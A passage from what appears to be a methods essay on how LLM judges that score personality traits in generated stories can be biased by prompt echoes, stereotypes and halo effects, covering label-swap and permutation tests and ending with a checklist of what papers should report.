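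People's descriptions of themselves are evidence about them, so an effect of 0.8 isn't automatically a mistake. A contradiction may also make the narrator seem ironic or lacking in self-knowledge. Blind human raters can provide a comparison. If the claim moves their scores by 0.3 and the judge's by 0.8, the judge gives it more weight than they do.

No published study seems to have run this test on persona text, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows why it would be useful. The paper's judge looks at vocabulary, such as "matey" and "doubloons", and tone to decide whether a model has become more like a pirate. Clear evidence of either is enough for a yes. That rule is fair for a pirate persona, which is mostly a way of talking, but a similar rule for extraversion would count a lonely narrator as extraverted for using words associated with the trait.

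Researchers can also produce the same trait by different means, such as a persona prompt and the kind of steering that Bhandari and colleagues used, which leaves no prompt to echo. Suppose blind human raters give both the prompted stories and the steered stories an average of 4.0 for extraversion. If the judge gives the prompted stories 4.6 and the steered stories 4.0, it's responding to something particular to the prompted stories, quite possibly echoes of the prompt.

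Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because the judge might be scoring the behaviour in both sets or recognising both as "the extraverts". The comparison also depends on how well the researchers matched the stories, and human raters may respond to echoes too. Counting specific behaviours, such as how often the narrator starts a conversation, would be a useful second way to match the stories.

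The judge's scores for unassigned traits can reveal that it is relying on a stereotype. Suppose the researchers assign only extraversion but have the judge score all five traits. A judge that has guessed the narrator is meant to be an extravert may also rate her as warm, adventurous and relaxed, even in a story where she is sociable but terrified of what people think of her.

Some change in the other traits is legitimate, because the traits are related in real people. *ActTraitBench* (2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism among 94 people, and 0.39 between extraversion and conscientiousness. If characters follow the first correlation, those who differ by two standard deviations in extraversion should differ by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in neuroticism. The writing model's output may also follow the same stereotype and portray extraverts as relaxed, and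 the judge would then be right to score them that way.

Human raters also let one impression influence others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the correlation between essay trait scores after adjusting for rater severity and overall quality. On one set of essays, the median for the judge models was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The raw correlations were much higher, mainly because good writers tend to do well on several traits. A raw correlation between trait scores is therefore weak evidence of a stock profile.

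Scoring each trait in a separate call reduces the risk of a halo effect. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion. But a judge that recognises the condition in one call can also recognise it in the others.

Variation within a condition is more informative. A judge that uses a stock profile will give all the extraverts' stories similar neuroticism scores, whatever happens in them. If the judge is scoring the stories themselves, its scores should rise and fall with those of blind human raters. Researchers can make the difference clearer by assigning every combination of traits, as in *PersonaLLM*, so that half the extraverts are meant to be anxious. They also need scores for characters with no assigned trait, like those Nagao and colleagues collected, to see whether each trait's score rose or fell.

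### Reshuffling the condition labels

A permutation test creates sham arms from existing scores. The researcher randomly reassigns the condition labels to the stories, recalculates the gap between conditions, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real gap is larger than almost all the reshuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for it. If k of 10,000 reshuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one in either direction, the p-value is (k + 1) / 10,001.

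Ten stories, five in each condition, can be assigned in only 252 ways, so the researcher can check all of them. For the judge who scored behaviour, 52 assignments produce a gap of at least 2.0 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The scores from the judge who spotted the condition and gave stock scores also had a gap of 2.0, but only 2 assignments produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.008.

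A judge who guesses the condition and ignores the behaviour can get a more convincing result than one who scores the behaviour. A permutation test can show that the scores are related to the conditions, but not whether the judge scored the behaviour or guessed the condition.

The test is still a good way to analyse blind experiments. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, argues that when an experiment needs blinding, any analysis that doesn't compare the result with all the possible randomisations may mislead. The reshuffling has to follow the original design. If ten characters wrote ten stories each, the researcher should move all of a character's stories together, because they resemble one another.

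A researcher can also use a permutation test on a label swap. If labels have no effect, each story's two scores are interchangeable, so the researcher randomly switches them within stories and recalculates the label effect. A clear result applies to the stories and judge tested. As Usami and colleagues note about their own tests, it doesn't establish how other judges or a whole model family would behave.

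### What a paper should report

Few clinical trials report how well their blinding worked. Webster and colleagues put the share at 2–24%, and *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review of 112 psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which had checked their blinding. Persona researchers can check more easily because they can save every prompt and query the judge again.

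Good records matter even for simple statistics. *Memory Inception* (2026) steered one trait and had a judge score all five, but its researchers later couldn't recover the exact definition of their measure of unwanted change. By contrast, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) states that its physicians saw only the case and the response, not the model, the condition or the judges' labels, and explains why one physician's ratings were excluded.

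Excluding a judge's unreadable answers can create a difference between conditions. In one test by Usami and colleagues, 211 of a judge's 612 answers broke the required format, so they withheld that judge's results. If emoji in the extraverts' stories made a judge's answers harder for the software to read, excluding the unreadable answers would remove more stories from the extravert condition than from the other.

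A paper that uses blind trait scores should report:

- the exact judge input, with one complete example, the model version and settings, and the rules for reading its answers
- what the researchers masked, in the prompt and in the text, and what they left visible
- the order of the texts, including how they were shuffled, the random seed and the number of texts per call
- exclusions in each condition, covering failed calls, unreadable answers, dropped texts and dropped raters, with the reasons
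- guess rates, as counts of correct, incorrect and "don't know" answers for each condition, with the wording of the question
- label effects for each trait, with the average scores under the "high" label, the "low" label and no label
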